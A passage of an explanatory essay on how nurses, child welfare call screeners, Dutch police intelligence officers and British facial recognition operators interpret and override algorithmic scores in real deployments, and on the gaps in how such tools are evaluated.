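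The nurses hoped to improve their own readings by comparing them with the software's. They also hoped the software's results would help convince the clinics' doctors, who often dismissed their assessments. "They don't believe us," one nurse said, and another expected the software to confirm what the nurses already knew. Photographs that the software rejected would not serve either purpose.

Beede (2020), in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*, explains that the software might label a photograph ungradable because a blur or dark area could hide something needed for a definite result. A nurse who sees a mostly clear retina with no sign of disease might consider the same photograph normal. Both could be right, since the visible part of the retina may be healthy while nobody can tell what is in the dark part. Clinicians also differ in what they consider gradable, depending on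 their equipment and experience.

For an early version of the model, 54 eye doctors licensed or training in the United States graded a collection of 128,175 photographs, including judging whether each one was clear enough to grade. If the version used in Thailand still relied on those judgments, Thai nurses were working to a standard of photography set by doctors in another country.

### What the nurses did about rejected images

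The software rejected more than a fifth of the images, according to MIT Technology Review. Its developers had trained it on high-quality scans and designed it to reject poor ones to keep its results accurate. But the nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light. Under the study's original rules, a patient with an ungradable photograph had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was hard for people without a car or time off work.

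Nurses were especially frustrated when they saw no disease in a rejected photograph and thought the referral unnecessary. They sometimes spent time retaking or editing the picture. A new photograph in better light could solve the problem, but editing might be risky because brightening a dark area could get an image past the quality check without recovering the missing detail.

NZ Optics' *Adding a human perspective to AI* reports that some nurses discouraged patients from taking part in the study out of concern about the time, cost and travel that an immediate referral could require. This advice made sense for patients with healthy retinas who faced a long journey, but not for those with disease in a part of the retina that the photograph did not show. It may also have affected the trial's results if the patients who stayed away were those who found travel hardest.

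The nurses could not easily check whether they were right about the rejected photographs. A specialist at another clinic would examine the patient, and unless the result came back, the nurse would remember a healthy-looking picture and a trip that seemed wasted. She could become more confident that the software was too strict without learning which photographs it had rejected correctly.

In response, Beede and her colleagues changed the study's rules to have eye specialists review the ungradable photographs alongside the patients' medical records, instead of referring these patients automatically. This spared some patients an unnecessary trip but returned part of the work to the specialists, whose shortage had been a reason for trying the software.

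The system also depended on the clinic's internet connection to upload each photograph for processing. At one clinic, where patients had been waiting since six in the morning, staff screened only ten in the first two hours. But when the system worked well, nurses could identify a patient with signs of disease and arrange a referral at once. Beede told MIT Technology Review about a nurse who was "unstoppable" with the tool and had screened 1,000 patients on her own.

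### What the earlier tests had left out

Google's software had already done well on retinal photographs from Thailand. *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (2019) tested it on 25,326 images from the national screening programme. The preprint, *Deep Learning vs. Human Graders for Classifying Severity Levels of Diabetic Retinopathy* (2018), reports that, compared with human graders, the software reduced the rate of missed cases by 23% and raised the false alert rate by 2%. But the test included only gradable images, so it could not measure how often the software would fail to give an answer.

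Leaving out those images can make the reported accuracy much higher. Suppose nurses take one photograph of each of 1,000 patients, and the software rejects 200 and correctly classifies 95% of the remaining 800. The developers can correctly report an accuracy of 95%, but of the 1,000 patients, 760 get a right answer that day, 40 get a wrong one and 200 get none. A nurse who has heard the 95% figure and expects an answer for almost every patient will be disappointed.

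Better labels would not have revealed this problem. Google's researchers were working on label quality at the time, and *Improving the Effectiveness of Diabetic Retinopathy Models* (Sayres and Krause, 2018), a post announcing a new partner in Thailand, discusses it. Accurate labels help to show whether the software's answers are right, but they give no information about photographs left out of the test or the burden a referral places on the patient.

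The published tests had a label for every image, and the pilot at Urbanside raised doubts about whether those labels were right. The doctors there also had more power than the Thai nurses to act on what they learned. They could examine, debate and change a label, as they did for enlarged hearts. The nurses could take another picture or advise a patient not to take part, but they could not change the quality threshold or the referral rule. The rule changed because researchers were there to watch what the nurses did.

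### Later results and routine care

*Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Ruamviboonsuk et al., 2022) reports results for 7,651 patients in Thailand's screening programme between December 2018 and March 2020. The software was 94.7% accurate in detecting sight-threatening disease, compared with 93.5% for the retina specialists who checked its work. It caught 91.4% of cases, while the specialists caught 84.8%, and the false alert rates were almost the same. A commentary, *Artificial Intelligence Deployment Diabetic Retinopathy*, describes this as the software's first real-time use with patients in the national programme.

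In the study, 31.5% of patients were referred to a specialist. That figure includes people with retinopathy, swelling at the centre of the retina, poor eyesight or ungradable photographs. It helps a hospital plan appointments, but a nurse who wants to know how often the software will reject her photographs needs a separate count of the ungradable ones.

Specialists checked every image in this study as a safety measure, which also let the researchers find cases the software had missed. Few programmes could do this permanently, since it takes as much specialist time as screening without software. Thailand's Ministry of Public Health has registered a further study, *Expansion of Integrated AI Solution for Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Thailand*, that compares AI screening with screening by healthcare staff.

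A cheaper approach is to check a random sample. Retinal Physician's *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy* (2026) describes an independent evaluation of 20,258 screening episodes in England, which found that software could replace the first human grader at reasonable cost, with people checking every positive case and a random 10% of the negative ones. Suppose the software clears 10,000 people in a year and 20 of them have the disease. A 10% check would find two of the 20 on average, and in about one year in eight it would find none. A national programme could use such checks to get a fair estimate of how many cases the software misses, but a single clinic would learn very little from them.

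Evaluations of breast imaging still face the problem that Urbanside's managers raised about follow-up. DeepLearning.AI's *AI Mammogram Diagnosis Under Real-World Conditions* describes a study of Google's mammogram software in clinics. The researchers checked after three months whether each patient had cancer. The software caught more cancers than the first human reader, with no statistically significant difference in how well the two recognised healthy patients. Three months is long enough for a biopsy after a suspicious scan, but a cancer that everyone missed may take much longer to appear. If only the software flags a cancer and nobody acts on it, the researchers may count the flag as a false alarm.

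It is unclear whether staff who use imaging tools now routinely receive performance figures for their own hospital or clinic. National results cannot replace these figures, because lighting, cameras and patients differ from place to place. Knowing what share of patients with rejected photographs at their own clinics turned out to have the disease would have helped the Thai nurses decide whether a patient without a car should make the journey.

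## Risk scores in a child welfare call centre

Since August 2016, child abuse hotline staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, have used a risk score from the Allegheny Family Screening Tool to help decide which reports to investigate. When they close a report without investigating, nobody visits the family, and the staff may never learn whether they were right. The tool was a live deployment rather than a trial, but it is still useful for understanding trials because a fault in its first year gave some families the wrong score, and researchers later checked how staff had responded. Such field evidence is rare, since nobody could ethically give child protection workers wrong scores on purpose.

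A call screener takes a report from someone such as a teacher or relative, looks up the family in county records and runs the risk-scoring tool. The screener then recommends investigating the report ("screening in") or closing it, and a supervisor makes the final decision. The law requires an investigation of some reports, including those of sexual abuse, so the score matters mainly for the others.

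In a review of research on such tools, Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024) explains that the developers analysed nearly 77,000 reports from 2010 to 2014, using up to 800 pieces of administrative data about each, including data on earlier reports, criminal justice and mental health treatment. The first version had two models, one for the chance that a child would be placed outside the home and one for the chance of another report. The county later dropped the second, because a high score could reflect something other than serious abuse or neglect. The tool now estimates the chance that a judge will order the child's removal from home within two years.

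The screener sees a score from 1 to 20, which ranks a child by predicted risk. Each score covers 5% of children, so a child who scores 20 is in the top 5%. The score does not give the probability of removal. In the first version, the screen displayed the highest score that either model gave any child in the report. If any child scored 18 or more for placement, it also displayed a "mandatory screen-in" label, and the screener needed a supervisor's approval to close the report.

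### A fault that changed the scores

After the launch, some of the tool's database queries wrongly returned zeros, so it could treat a family with a long history as having none. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with the ones staff saw between August 2016 and December 2017. They analysed 11,802 reports that had a score and on which staff had a choice. Most displayed scores were equal or very close to the recalculated ones, but some were far off.

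Staff did not simply follow the screen. Among reports with the same displayed score, the share they investigated varied with the correct score.

| Reports | Share investigated |
|---|---|
| All reports labelled mandatory | 66% |
| Reports labelled mandatory by mistake | 57% |
| Displayed score 11 to 15, correct score higher | almost 60% |
| Other reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15 | about 30% |

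Staff's decisions matched the correct scores better than the displayed ones. This pattern was much clearer when the displayed score was too low. When it was too high, the pattern appeared only in the highest range. Staff sent most of the reports that were mistakenly labelled mandatory for investigation. Some of these labelling mistakes may have been trivial, since a report that should have scored 17 needed only one extra point to get the label.

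Among investigated reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, investigators opened a case for more than half of those whose score was too low, compared with 15% of the others. This suggests that staff had good reason to investigate the reports that were scored too low.

### Whether the screeners noticed

The Allegheny County Department of Human Services cites the result as a sign that staff find the score helpful without relying on it too much. But staff can avoid the effects of a wrong score without noticing that it is wrong. Suppose 200 reports show a score of 13. The score is correct for 100 of them, but the other 100 should have scored 18, and the software missed the family's history. A screener who never looks at the score reads each family's records and recommends investigating 30 of the first group and 60 of the second. Her decisions match the table, but she has not detected any of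 the wrong scores.

This explanation seems more likely than staff having detected the fault. Staff could still see the correct records in the county's data system while the tool was misreading them. They also looked up the family before running the tool, so many probably had an opinion before they saw the score. De-Arteaga and colleagues say that workers might have detected the fault if the tool had displayed its inputs, which implies that they had not detected it from the scores alone. The researchers add that displaying the inputs could have discouraged workers from reading the original records, making them more likely to miss cases.

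The tool had some influence on decisions. Staff investigated about 45% of reports both before and after the launch, but among reports that deserved the mandatory label, the share investigated rose from 58% to 71%. It is hard to tell how much of this rise came from the displayed score. After the launch, staff investigated about the same share of these reports whether the displayed score was right or much too low. If the label had caused the rise, staff should have investigated reports that wrongly lacked it less often, though there may have been too few badly wrong scores to reveal a difference.

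The recalculation could also have exaggerated how well staff did. Information about a family changes as a case develops, and a different adult may turn out to be the suspected perpetrator. An investigation could therefore raise the recalculated score, making it look as if staff had noticed that the original score was too low. De-Arteaga and colleagues think such changes affected the scores less than the faulty queries did.

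The screeners had learned to read the records before the tool existed, and the researchers wonder whether later recruits would do as well. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022), which studied the same fault, found that among reports with the same characteristics and displayed scores, senior screeners investigated more than junior and temporary ones. This shows that senior screeners were more cautious, but not that they were better at catching errors.

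Other evidence suggests that people can make good use of a score without checking it. *Better Together?* (2025) reports a field experiment in child protection that randomised which cases workers assessed with an algorithmic tool. With the tool, workers' discussions shifted towards topics that its inputs did not cover, and harm to children fell. To measure whether workers notice a wrong score, researchers would need to know what score the workers expected before seeing it, and Allegheny's screeners were already making such guesses for fun.

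### Betting on the score

For *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (2022), Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues spent about 37 hours observing and interviewing nine call screeners and four supervisors. The risk-scoring tool had been in use for nearly five years, and four of the nine screeners had never done the job without it. Staff remembered being shown how to run the tool, but few recalled any official information about which data it used or how much each item counted. One screener asked the interviewer how it worked. In an earlier evaluation, *Allegheny County Predictive Risk Modeling Tool Implementation* (2019), screening staff had reported a good understanding of the tool, but they may have meant that they knew how to use it.

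The screeners taught themselves how the tool scored families by researching a family, betting with colleagues on the score and then running the tool. They shared an open office and discussed surprising results, although the official procedure gave each report to one screener and one supervisor. Some also ran the tool twice, once without a family member, to see how much that person changed the score. This test is sensible but cannot isolate one factor. Leaving out a father, for example, removes his whole record and also changes the number of people in the report.

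Kawakami and colleagues report that the screeners' guesses were often accurate, but they did not measure how often. Eight of the nine screeners had been doing the job for at least a year, unlike participants in most laboratory tests of prediction. But they learned only what score to expect from the game, since they did not find out whether the child later came to harm. They could therefore become very good at predicting the score even if it was a poor guide to the child's risk.

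Kawakami and colleagues compared the staff's beliefs with the county's published description of the model.

| What some staff believed | What the description said |
|---|---|
| Many earlier reports raise the score | They do |
| Younger alleged victims get higher scores | Largely true |
| More people in a report raise the score | More parents, victims or alleged perpetrators do, but more children lower it |
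| Mental health treatment raises the score | Substance abuse records raise it slightly, but records of neurotic disorders lower it slightly |
| Receiving public benefits raises the score | The model stopped using these records in November 2018 |
| The type of allegation has little or no effect | The model has used broad categories of allegation since 2018 |

The last two beliefs may once have been correct. The county added the type of allegation because staff had asked for it, but some of them did not know that the tool used it. One screener told the researchers that allegations had no effect, then added new ones, ran the tool again and saw the score rise. Staff were mostly right about whether a factor raised or lowered the score, but the researchers could not tell whether staff were right about how much it mattered.

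Screeners used their beliefs about the inputs to decide which scores to discount, like the doctors who suspected that blood cultures set off sepsis alerts. If parents in a custody dispute kept reporting each other, staff might attribute a high score to the number of reports and override it. This is reasonable if the reports caused the high score, but one screener admitted to constantly "assuming that [one particular factor] is what has to be driving the score", and they had no way to check.

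Guessing the score could help staff notice a technical fault, because a badly wrong score would differ from what they expected. But surprising scores were common enough that a faulty one might not stand out. One supervisor saw a score change from 14 to 7 with no apparent change in the information. Kawakami and colleagues do not identify the cause. Such experiences led some staff to regard the tool as unreliable in general, rather than to suspect a particular fault that somebody could fix.

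Staff could report doubts through a text box in the tool, but several found the replies unhelpful or dismissive. One said the replies mostly explained "why the score is actually right". Some stopped giving feedback, so the county could have missed a real fault even if a screener had noticed it.

Staff also felt pressure to agree with the tool, so their decisions did not reliably show what they believed. An analytics team held monthly meetings about how often staff overrode mandatory screen-ins. One screener said the score had never changed a recommendation, but then, while a researcher watched, switched from recommending that a report be closed to recommending an investigation. "I have to recommend it," the screener explained, although the score was below the mandatory level.

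### Why staff knew so little

The county had published plenty of documentation about the model online but deliberately told its staff little about it. According to Kawakami and colleagues, the tool's designers and administrators worried that staff who knew how it worked might change what they entered to get the score they wanted. The concern was reasonable because screeners choose the type of allegation and list the people involved.

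The researchers reply that it is unclear whether secrecy achieved its aim, because staff formed theories about how the score worked anyway and acted on them. One person, who believed that the type of allegation affected the score, avoided going "super crazy on allegations" when entering them, to keep the score from rising unfairly. Secrecy also had drawbacks, since staff tended to distrust the tool and did not feel equipped to use it well.

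Staff might have altered more entries if they had known the exact weights, so one example does not show that secrecy failed. But the county could tell them a lot without revealing the weights. Knowing how often children with a score of 19 are later removed from home, for example, helps a screener interpret the score without helping her change it. The researchers recommend training on where a tool is likely to err and which factors it cannot take into account.

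### Removal within two years and safety today

Screeners usually want to know whether a child is safe now, but the tool predicts removal over two years. Even a perfectly calculated score therefore doesn't measure immediate safety. One supervisor gave the example of a 15- or 16-year-old reported only for missing school. The tool may give a high score because of the family's history while the supervisor sees no immediate danger, and both assessments could be right.

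The county intended the longer forecast to complement the screeners' short-term view. Some staff were open to this but did not know how to combine the two, and others thought long-term risk should not decide the matter at all. A screener who says the score was wrong could therefore mean several things.

| Possible meaning | Evidence that would help settle it |
|---|---|
| The software miscalculated the score | A recalculation from the correct records |
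| The model forecasts removal badly | Two years of outcomes for many children with similar scores |
| The child is not in danger now | An investigation |
| Removal is a poor measure of harm | Evidence about harm to children who stayed at home |

De-Arteaga and colleagues studied only the first kind of error, miscalculated scores. The screeners complained mostly about the third and fourth kinds, so their frequent disagreement with the tool does not show that they could detect a miscalculation. A single case is also little evidence of the second kind, because a child with a high score may well stay at home even if the model is good.

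Whether a child is removed depends partly on what staff decide. One screener objected that the agency's involvement raises the risk of removal, "because we're the only ones that can remove the children". If a high score leads staff to investigate and the investigation leads to removal, the forecast will look correct. If a supervisor overrides the score and closes the report, removal becomes less likely unless someone reports the family again, so the override may look correct even if the child is being harmed. Comparing scores with later removals therefore cannot fully separate the quality of the forecast from the effects of acting on it.

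The county's descriptions of the tool could add to the confusion. According to its 2024 review, the tool predicts court-ordered removal. An older version of the county's *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* page refers to "future involvement in child welfare", which could include much milder outcomes, while the newer version refers to "experiencing harm within two years". The county ultimately cares about harm, but a child can suffer harm without being removed. A new screener who read only the newer page could easily take a high score as a warning that the child is in danger.

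### The tool in 2026

The county still presents the tool as part of its work, but by 2024 it had changed what screeners see. If the score is 18 to 20 and at least one child is under 16, the screen displays "high-risk protocol" instead of a number, and the default decision is to investigate. If the score is 1 to 12 and every child is at least seven, it displays "low-risk protocol", and the default is to close the report. Supervisors can override both defaults and regularly do.

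The study of the fault may therefore be a poor guide to what would happen if the fault returned now. In the first version, a score that was too low left staff free to decide for themselves. Now, a wrongly low score could make closing the report the default, and staff would have to notice a reason to change it. The Pulitzer Center, an American journalism organisation, reports that families cannot find out their scores, so they are also badly placed to help catch the error.

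Recent research suggests that the screeners' reactions are not unique to Allegheny. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Wildeman and colleagues, 2026) analyses transcripts of caseworkers' discussions from Douglas County, Colorado, which the Allegheny review lists as having a similar tool. The caseworkers paid attention to very high and very low scores but disregarded those in the middle, as Allegheny's staff had generally done. When they disagreed with a score, they said that the tool put too much weight on the past and lacked context. This may often be true, but it can explain almost any disagreement, so staff could also mistake a miscalculated score for an ordinary limitation of the tool.

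More agencies may soon face these problems. *The Number That Knocks* (PMC Intelligence Desk, 2026), an advocacy newsletter highly critical of such tools, describes a $6 million federal programme to fund pilots of predictive analytics in child welfare, including at hotlines. It also reports that a federal disability discrimination inquiry into the Allegheny tool, open since 2022, had produced no public findings by July 2026.

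In its 2024 review, the Allegheny County Department of Human Services acknowledged that staff understood little about how the tool calculated its scores, and planned a training module on the science behind it. The department was also considering separate scores for different outcomes, which could make it clearer what each number predicts. It also planned to give screeners feedback on overrides that improved or weakened the tool's performance. This feedback should work best for reports that led to an investigation, because when staff close a report despite a high score, the county will learn of a mistake only if the family comes to its attention again.

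## Crime forecasts and their interpreters in the Dutch police

Call screeners in Allegheny County could override a risk score but did not rewrite it. The Dutch police put staff between a crime forecasting system and the managers who acted on its forecasts. Within a few years, these staff went from copying out the forecasts to replacing them with their own advice, without the managers noticing.

The Dutch police built the Crime Anticipation System (CAS) themselves and first used it in 2013. It divided the map into squares of 125 by 125 metres and estimated how likely certain crimes were in each. In her doctoral dissertation, *Behind the scenes of artificial intelligence*, Waardenburg (2021) explains that CAS covered common crimes that victims often report, such as burglary and robbery, so the developers had plenty of records. For each square, they took three years of data at two-week intervals.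 Each entry held 47 variables and recorded whether the crime happened in the following two weeks. Of these variables, 28 described past crime, such as the number of burglaries in the last two weeks, and 19 described the population and housing, such as the average house price.

The model was a logistic regression, which adds up the variables after giving each a weight:

log-odds of a crime = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + b₄₇x₄₇

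Each x is a fact about the square, and each b is the weight the model learned for it. A higher total means a higher estimated chance of crime. If the chance passed a threshold, CAS coloured the square on a map, with darker colours for higher risks. Managers were supposed to use the map to decide where and when to send patrols, so the police could prevent crimes instead of reacting to them.

CAS did better than chance but missed most burglaries. In *Predictive policing*, an evaluation published by the Dutch Police Academy, Mali, Bronkhorst-Giesen and den Hengst (2017) report that it marked the 3% of squares with the highest risk. In Amsterdam, these contained 13.5% of burglaries on average, 4.5 times as many as squares picked at random would. Including burglaries in neighbouring squares raises the figure to 30.6%, but this is less impressive because it counts a larger area. A square has up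 to eight neighbours, so the marked squares and their neighbours could cover as much as 27% of the city, or less if the marked squares were close together.

Even a good forecast would look wrong to most patrols. *CAS*, a presentation by the system's designer, Willems, lists 8,257 burglaries in Amsterdam in 2013, or about 318 every two weeks. If 13.5% of these fell in marked squares, that would be about 43. In a city of 10,000 squares, CAS would mark 300, and at least 257 of them would have no burglary in those two weeks. An officer who checks a face match can often find out quickly who the person is, but a patrol in a quiet street cannot tell whether the forecast was wrong, the burglar came later or the police car scared him off.

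### Staff who had to explain the map

Four local police teams tried CAS from mid-October 2015 to the start of February 2016. Information staff in each team were supposed to "enrich" the forecasts by working out why a square was at risk and what the police should do there. According to Mali and colleagues, they mostly added details of earlier burglaries, such as addresses, methods and descriptions of suspects, looking to confirm the forecasts rather than explain them. The staff openly distrusted the forecasts but also found them unsurprising. Mali and colleagues doubt that the staff's own estimates deserved more trust, since those estimates also came from records of past crime.

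*In the Land of the Blind, the One-Eyed Man Is King* (Waardenburg, Huysman and Sergeeva, 2022) examines what such staff did once CAS was in regular use. The fieldwork lasted 31 months, from October 2016 to April 2019, and centred on one police station in a large Dutch city. Waardenburg's dissertation, which includes a version of the study, reports 565 hours of observation and 33 interviews with intelligence officers, data scientists, managers and patrol officers. An earlier paper, *Hotspots and blind spots* (Waardenburg, Sergeeva and Huysman, 2018), covers the first 23 months. Waardenburg sat beside the intelligence officers, did some of their work and helped teach newcomers to use CAS, so she saw choices that the managers did not. But the department had only about 15 full-time staff, and she learned about other stations largely from regional and national meetings.

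The intelligence officers had previously looked up records for other police staff, a low-status job that required no technical training. Like the nurses who phoned doctors about sepsis alerts, they now had to pass on a score they could not explain. The researchers describe them as first messengers, then interpreters and finally curators.

As messengers, the officers typed every forecast into a document. CAS made forecasts for four types of crime in each of 42 four-hour blocks a week, so an officer had to select a time block 168 times. One officer assumed that the managers probably knew what was behind the predictions, but they did not, and they found the lists too long to use.

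### What the intelligence officers could not find out

To become interpreters, the intelligence officers needed to know why a square had turned red. One of them, whom Waardenburg calls Fred, said the right response depended on the reason. If there had been many crimes in a square, patrols might help, but if the residents were simply wealthy, the police should warn them to improve their locks. Another officer said that even the top three variables behind each forecast would be useful.

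The data scientists sent a list of all the variables but said it was hard to tell from the algorithm why it had made a particular forecast. Waardenburg treats this problem as insurmountable because machine learning is opaque, but logistic regression is a poor example of such opacity. For any square, a developer can multiply each variable by its weight, compare the results with those for an average square and list the three variables that raised the score most. Such a list would have answered the officers' question, although related variables can share or swap weight, and a variable that raises the score may not cause any burglaries.

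Mali and colleagues found that crime history largely determined the pilot version's forecasts and that the other variables hardly mattered. The teams did not know this at the time, and anyone who did would have been slower to attribute a red square to the people who lived there.

The intelligence officers did make one good discovery from police records, which was that CAS seemed to use only the start of the period in which a burglary could have happened. When residents come home to find that someone has broken in, the report gives a period such as 8:00 to 18:00. Using only the start would explain why CAS predicted so many burglaries in the morning. If the risk were spread evenly over those ten hours, only 40% of it would fall between 8:00 and 12:00. The officers suggested another method, but the data scientists replied that their own was the only scientifically proven one. When an officer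 reported forecasts of car burglaries in a place where cars were not allowed, a data scientist insisted that it was a parking area. Waardenburg does not settle who was right. After such exchanges, the officers stopped expecting the developers to help.

### Choosing, explaining and replacing forecasts

The managers wanted short and concrete advice, so the officers cut the average of 28 time blocks to five and the 56 locations to two. They also deleted burglary forecasts for areas with no burglary the week before. This made the remaining forecasts look more sensible but removed the ones that gave the police information they could not have learned from the previous week's reports.

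They then added reasons of their own, such as "mainly student houses", outdated locks or a nearby centre for former convicts. These details could be true and useful without having affected the forecast. Most neighbourhoods have some feature that could explain a burglary, so an officer who looks for a reason will usually find one, whether or not the forecast is accurate.

Some choices had little to do with risk. In November 2017, Waardenburg and colleagues observed an intelligence officer who had to choose between two squares that CAS often marked and two that it had never marked before. The officer and a colleague chose the new ones because they thought patrol officers would get bored with the same places.

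Eventually, as curators, the officers mostly stopped using CAS. They asked the local IT desk for an Excel-based tool for labelling police reports and looking for patterns. It made no predictions, but they could see how it reached its results, and it used the whole period in which a burglary might have happened. One officer said they would first identify a problem and then "double-check it with CAS". If they chose what to check and mentioned the forecasts that agreed, CAS could only add confidence to what they already thought.

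The head of intelligence told his staff to keep these choices from the managers, who "just need a clear recommendation". By the end, the recommendation was a single slide that gave no source. The managers usually followed it and still described their decisions as based on predictions. The data scientists also believed that the intelligence officers were still translating CAS forecasts, and only the officers knew that they had largely replaced the forecasts.

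### What patrol officers believed they were receiving

At a briefing in June 2018, patrol officers saw a slide that combined a forecast of nuisance with a named suspect. An intelligence officer had found him in police databases and added him by hand. Some patrol officers objected that he was a much tougher criminal and that watching him for mere nuisance was ridiculous. Their commander replied that the information came from the intelligence department, so there must be a reasonable link, and the discussion ended.

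The patrol officers had useful knowledge about the suspect, but they deferred to what they took to be data analysis. One had heard how many variables CAS used and concluded that the "machine must really be a monster". Another thought that neighbourhood officers were subjective and had their own agendas, whereas the data might show something different. But much of what he received was also the judgement of a colleague, who usually knew the streets less well.

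The slide also undid a decision by the system's developers, who had left out data on individuals to prevent profiling. CAS could therefore mark a square but not a person. Once an intelligence officer put a suspect's name beside the square, patrol officers could easily think the algorithm had selected him.

Fest et al. (2023) describe a shift in decision-making from officials who deal with the public to the professionals who design, build and manage data systems. At this station, much of the influence over decisions went to back-office staff who had neither built nor understood the model.

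### What a fall in burglary can show

While the intelligence officers were acting as interpreters, the station won a national award for the largest fall in burglaries, 47% in a year. Its managers gave much of the credit to the algorithm. Waardenburg points out that criminals may have moved to other crimes, such as cybercrime. A prize for the largest fall is also likely to go to a station that had an unusually bad previous year. And even if police work caused the fall, patrols were following heavily edited forecasts.

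Suppose that, without patrols, six burglaries would happen in the two squares the model ranks highest, and two in the squares an intelligence officer picks for variety. Patrols prevent half the burglaries in any square they visit. If they follow the officer, they prevent one burglary, when following the model would have prevented three, yet the managers may conclude that the model is weak. If the officer had known something the model did not and had picked better squares, the managers would have credited the model for her judgement.

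Comparing the original forecasts with later crime does not fully solve this problem. If patrols go to the two forecast squares and prevent three of the six burglaries that would have happened there, the forecast will look half as good as it was.

Patrols can also make a forecast look better than it was. If ten cases of nuisance occur in each of two squares, officers patrolling the first might record six of them but hear about only three in the second. The records would then show twice as much nuisance in the first square. A model trained on these records would rank that square higher, leading to more patrols there, which would again find more to record. This should matter less for burglary, since victims usually report it wherever the police are. It is unclear how large the effect was for CAS. The Dutch government's Algorithm Register, in *Crime Anticipation System (CAS)*, acknowledges the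 related weakness that the system depended on reports from citizens, and that a place with no reports may still need the police.

The official pilot had this difficulty too. Its planners assumed that total recorded crime would fall further, or rise less, in the pilot teams than elsewhere. Mali and colleagues added that staff might record more incidents, because working with forecasts would show them why good records matter. Better recording could therefore hide a real fall in crime.

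Mali and colleagues looked for effects by comparing each team's figures for September 2015 to February 2016 with those for the same months a year earlier. The teams used the forecasts for only about 16 of those 26 weeks, which would dilute any effect. The researchers did not claim they could prove an effect, and warned against crediting CAS for good results that might have other causes. The police still expanded the system, and by the end of 2017 more than 90 of the country's 168 stations were using it.

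### Whether local knowledge improved the forecasts

An intelligence officer who hears that the police have caught a local burglar can drop a forecast based on the burglar's past crimes. Staff may also do better than a model that has little to learn from. In *3 misverstanden over predictive policing*, Doeleman, Melchers and colleagues warn that algorithms may find no pattern when data are scarce or when a type of crime does not follow one. Waardenburg and the designer of CAS helped to write the article.

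However, in the best comparison with a human analyst, the algorithm did better. In a field experiment by Mohler et al. (2015), a different forecasting model predicted 1.4 to 2.2 times as much crime as a dedicated crime analyst who used existing intelligence and hotspot maps. Patrols that followed the model reduced crime by an average of 7.4%, while those that followed the analyst had no significant effect. The analyst made separate forecasts rather than correcting the model's, so the experiment does not show whether a person with local knowledge could improve a forecast.

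The case for local knowledge is therefore stronger when police decide what to do in a square than when they choose the square. A neighbourhood officer who knows that the locks are bad can suggest a remedy that CAS could not. To find out whether Fred and his colleagues also chose better squares than CAS, the station could have saved each original forecast, recorded every change and decided at random which version the patrols would follow.

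The police stopped using CAS before anyone published such a test. According to the Algorithm Register, which lists it as out of use, they decided to phase it out from 1 December 2025 after one of their regular evaluations. The entry gives no reason for the decision, which could reflect poor forecasts, cost or a change of policy. It also shows that the inputs had changed since Waardenburg's fieldwork. The final version used recent incidents in or around a square and the number of known suspects living nearby, but not house prices or the make-up of households. An intelligence officer who still explained a red square by its student houses would have been citing a factor that the model did not use.

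## Live facial recognition trials in British policing

British police testing live facial recognition can usually find out within minutes whether an alert was correct, unlike Dutch officers patrolling an area where software has predicted burglaries. When the software flags a passer-by who resembles someone the police are looking for, officers stop that person and ask who they are. They can check only the people they stop, so the results don't include wanted people who walk past without triggering an alert. If the software correctly flags a wanted person but an officer wrongly decides that the pictures show two different people, the police will count the alert as the software's mistake.

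### From a face in the crowd to a police stop

Before an operation, the police compile a watchlist, a set of photographs of people they want to find. The software turns each photograph into a template, a set of numbers that describes the face. A camera films people walking through a small area. The software makes a template of every face that appears clearly in the footage and compares it with the watchlist templates. Each comparison gives a similarity score between 0 and 1. If a score is above a set threshold, the system issues an alert and shows an operator both pictures.

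Officers then decide whether the pictures show the same person and whether to stop the person. British Transport Police's *Overt Live Facial Recognition Policy* (2026) forbids any action based on an alert alone. In its answers to common questions, the force promises two human checks before anyone approaches the person.

People can easily mistake the similarity score for a probability, but a score of 0.6 does not mean a 60% chance that the faces belong to the same person. The share of alerts that are correct also depends on the software and on how many people on the watchlist are in the crowd. British Transport Police calls its setting of 0.64 a "confidence threshold", which makes this mistake more likely.

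### What the operators made of the system

In *'Assisted' Facial Recognition and the Reinvention of Suspicion and Discretion*, Fussey, Davies and Innes describe how police used the technology in the first two long British trials. South Wales Police used it at 12 events in 2017 and 2018, and London's Metropolitan Police (the Met) ran ten operations between August 2016 and February 2019. Two operators usually sat in a van with the screens, while a team of officers waited on the street. Researchers observed them for 35 hours in Wales and more than 50 in London. They carried out the two studies separately and compared results only after collecting most of their data, so the similarities they found are fairly good evidence. South Wales Police paid for the Welsh study.

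In training, South Wales Police told operators to ignore the similarity scores and compare the pictures. The scores still seemed to influence operators, who commonly read them aloud and remarked on high ones. In several cases in London, a high score tipped the decision towards stopping someone.

An operator who is swayed by a high score provides a weaker check on the alert, because the system has already used that score to decide whether to issue it. However, ignoring the score wastes information, since alerts with higher scores should be right more often. To use a score of 0.62 well, an operator would need to know how often alerts with that score had been right in similar crowds.

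Some London officers also considered the offence listed beside the watchlist photograph. A serious offence can be a good reason to confirm someone's identity, but it has no bearing on how closely their face matches the photograph.

Other mistakes came from experience with older equipment. One officer in Wales, who was used to ordinary CCTV, zoomed the cameras out to show more of the street. With CCTV, this would have let him watch more people, but here it gave the computers so much more to process that the system stopped detecting faces. His idea of how the system worked was reasonable, because its screens looked much like CCTV.

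A narrow view showed the face that the software needed but could leave out the clothing and other details that officers relied on to find someone in a crowd. In Cardiff, the system issued an alert for a man riding a bicycle down the main shopping street, but the picture did not show the bicycle. The operators did not know he was on one, so they could not tell the officers outside, who were confused about how he had disappeared so quickly.

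The Met's briefings encouraged confidence in the system. Before an operation at a shopping centre in Stratford, east London, on 28 June 2018, an officer described it as "100% effective in spotting those uploaded into the system". Taken literally, this is a claim of perfect sensitivity, meaning that the system will raise an alert for everyone on the watchlist who walks past. The system issued four alerts that day. Operators judged all four credible, but identity checks confirmed none. The officer's claim could still have been true, since wrong alerts don't show whether the system missed anyone on the watchlist. But an officer who heard it could easily have drawn the different conclusion that alerts were reliable, which was false that day.

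South Wales Police later began calling an alert a "possible match". The new term gives operators a better idea of what an alert is than "match" does, although Fussey and colleagues did not test whether it changed anyone's decisions.

### Wrong alerts and long waits

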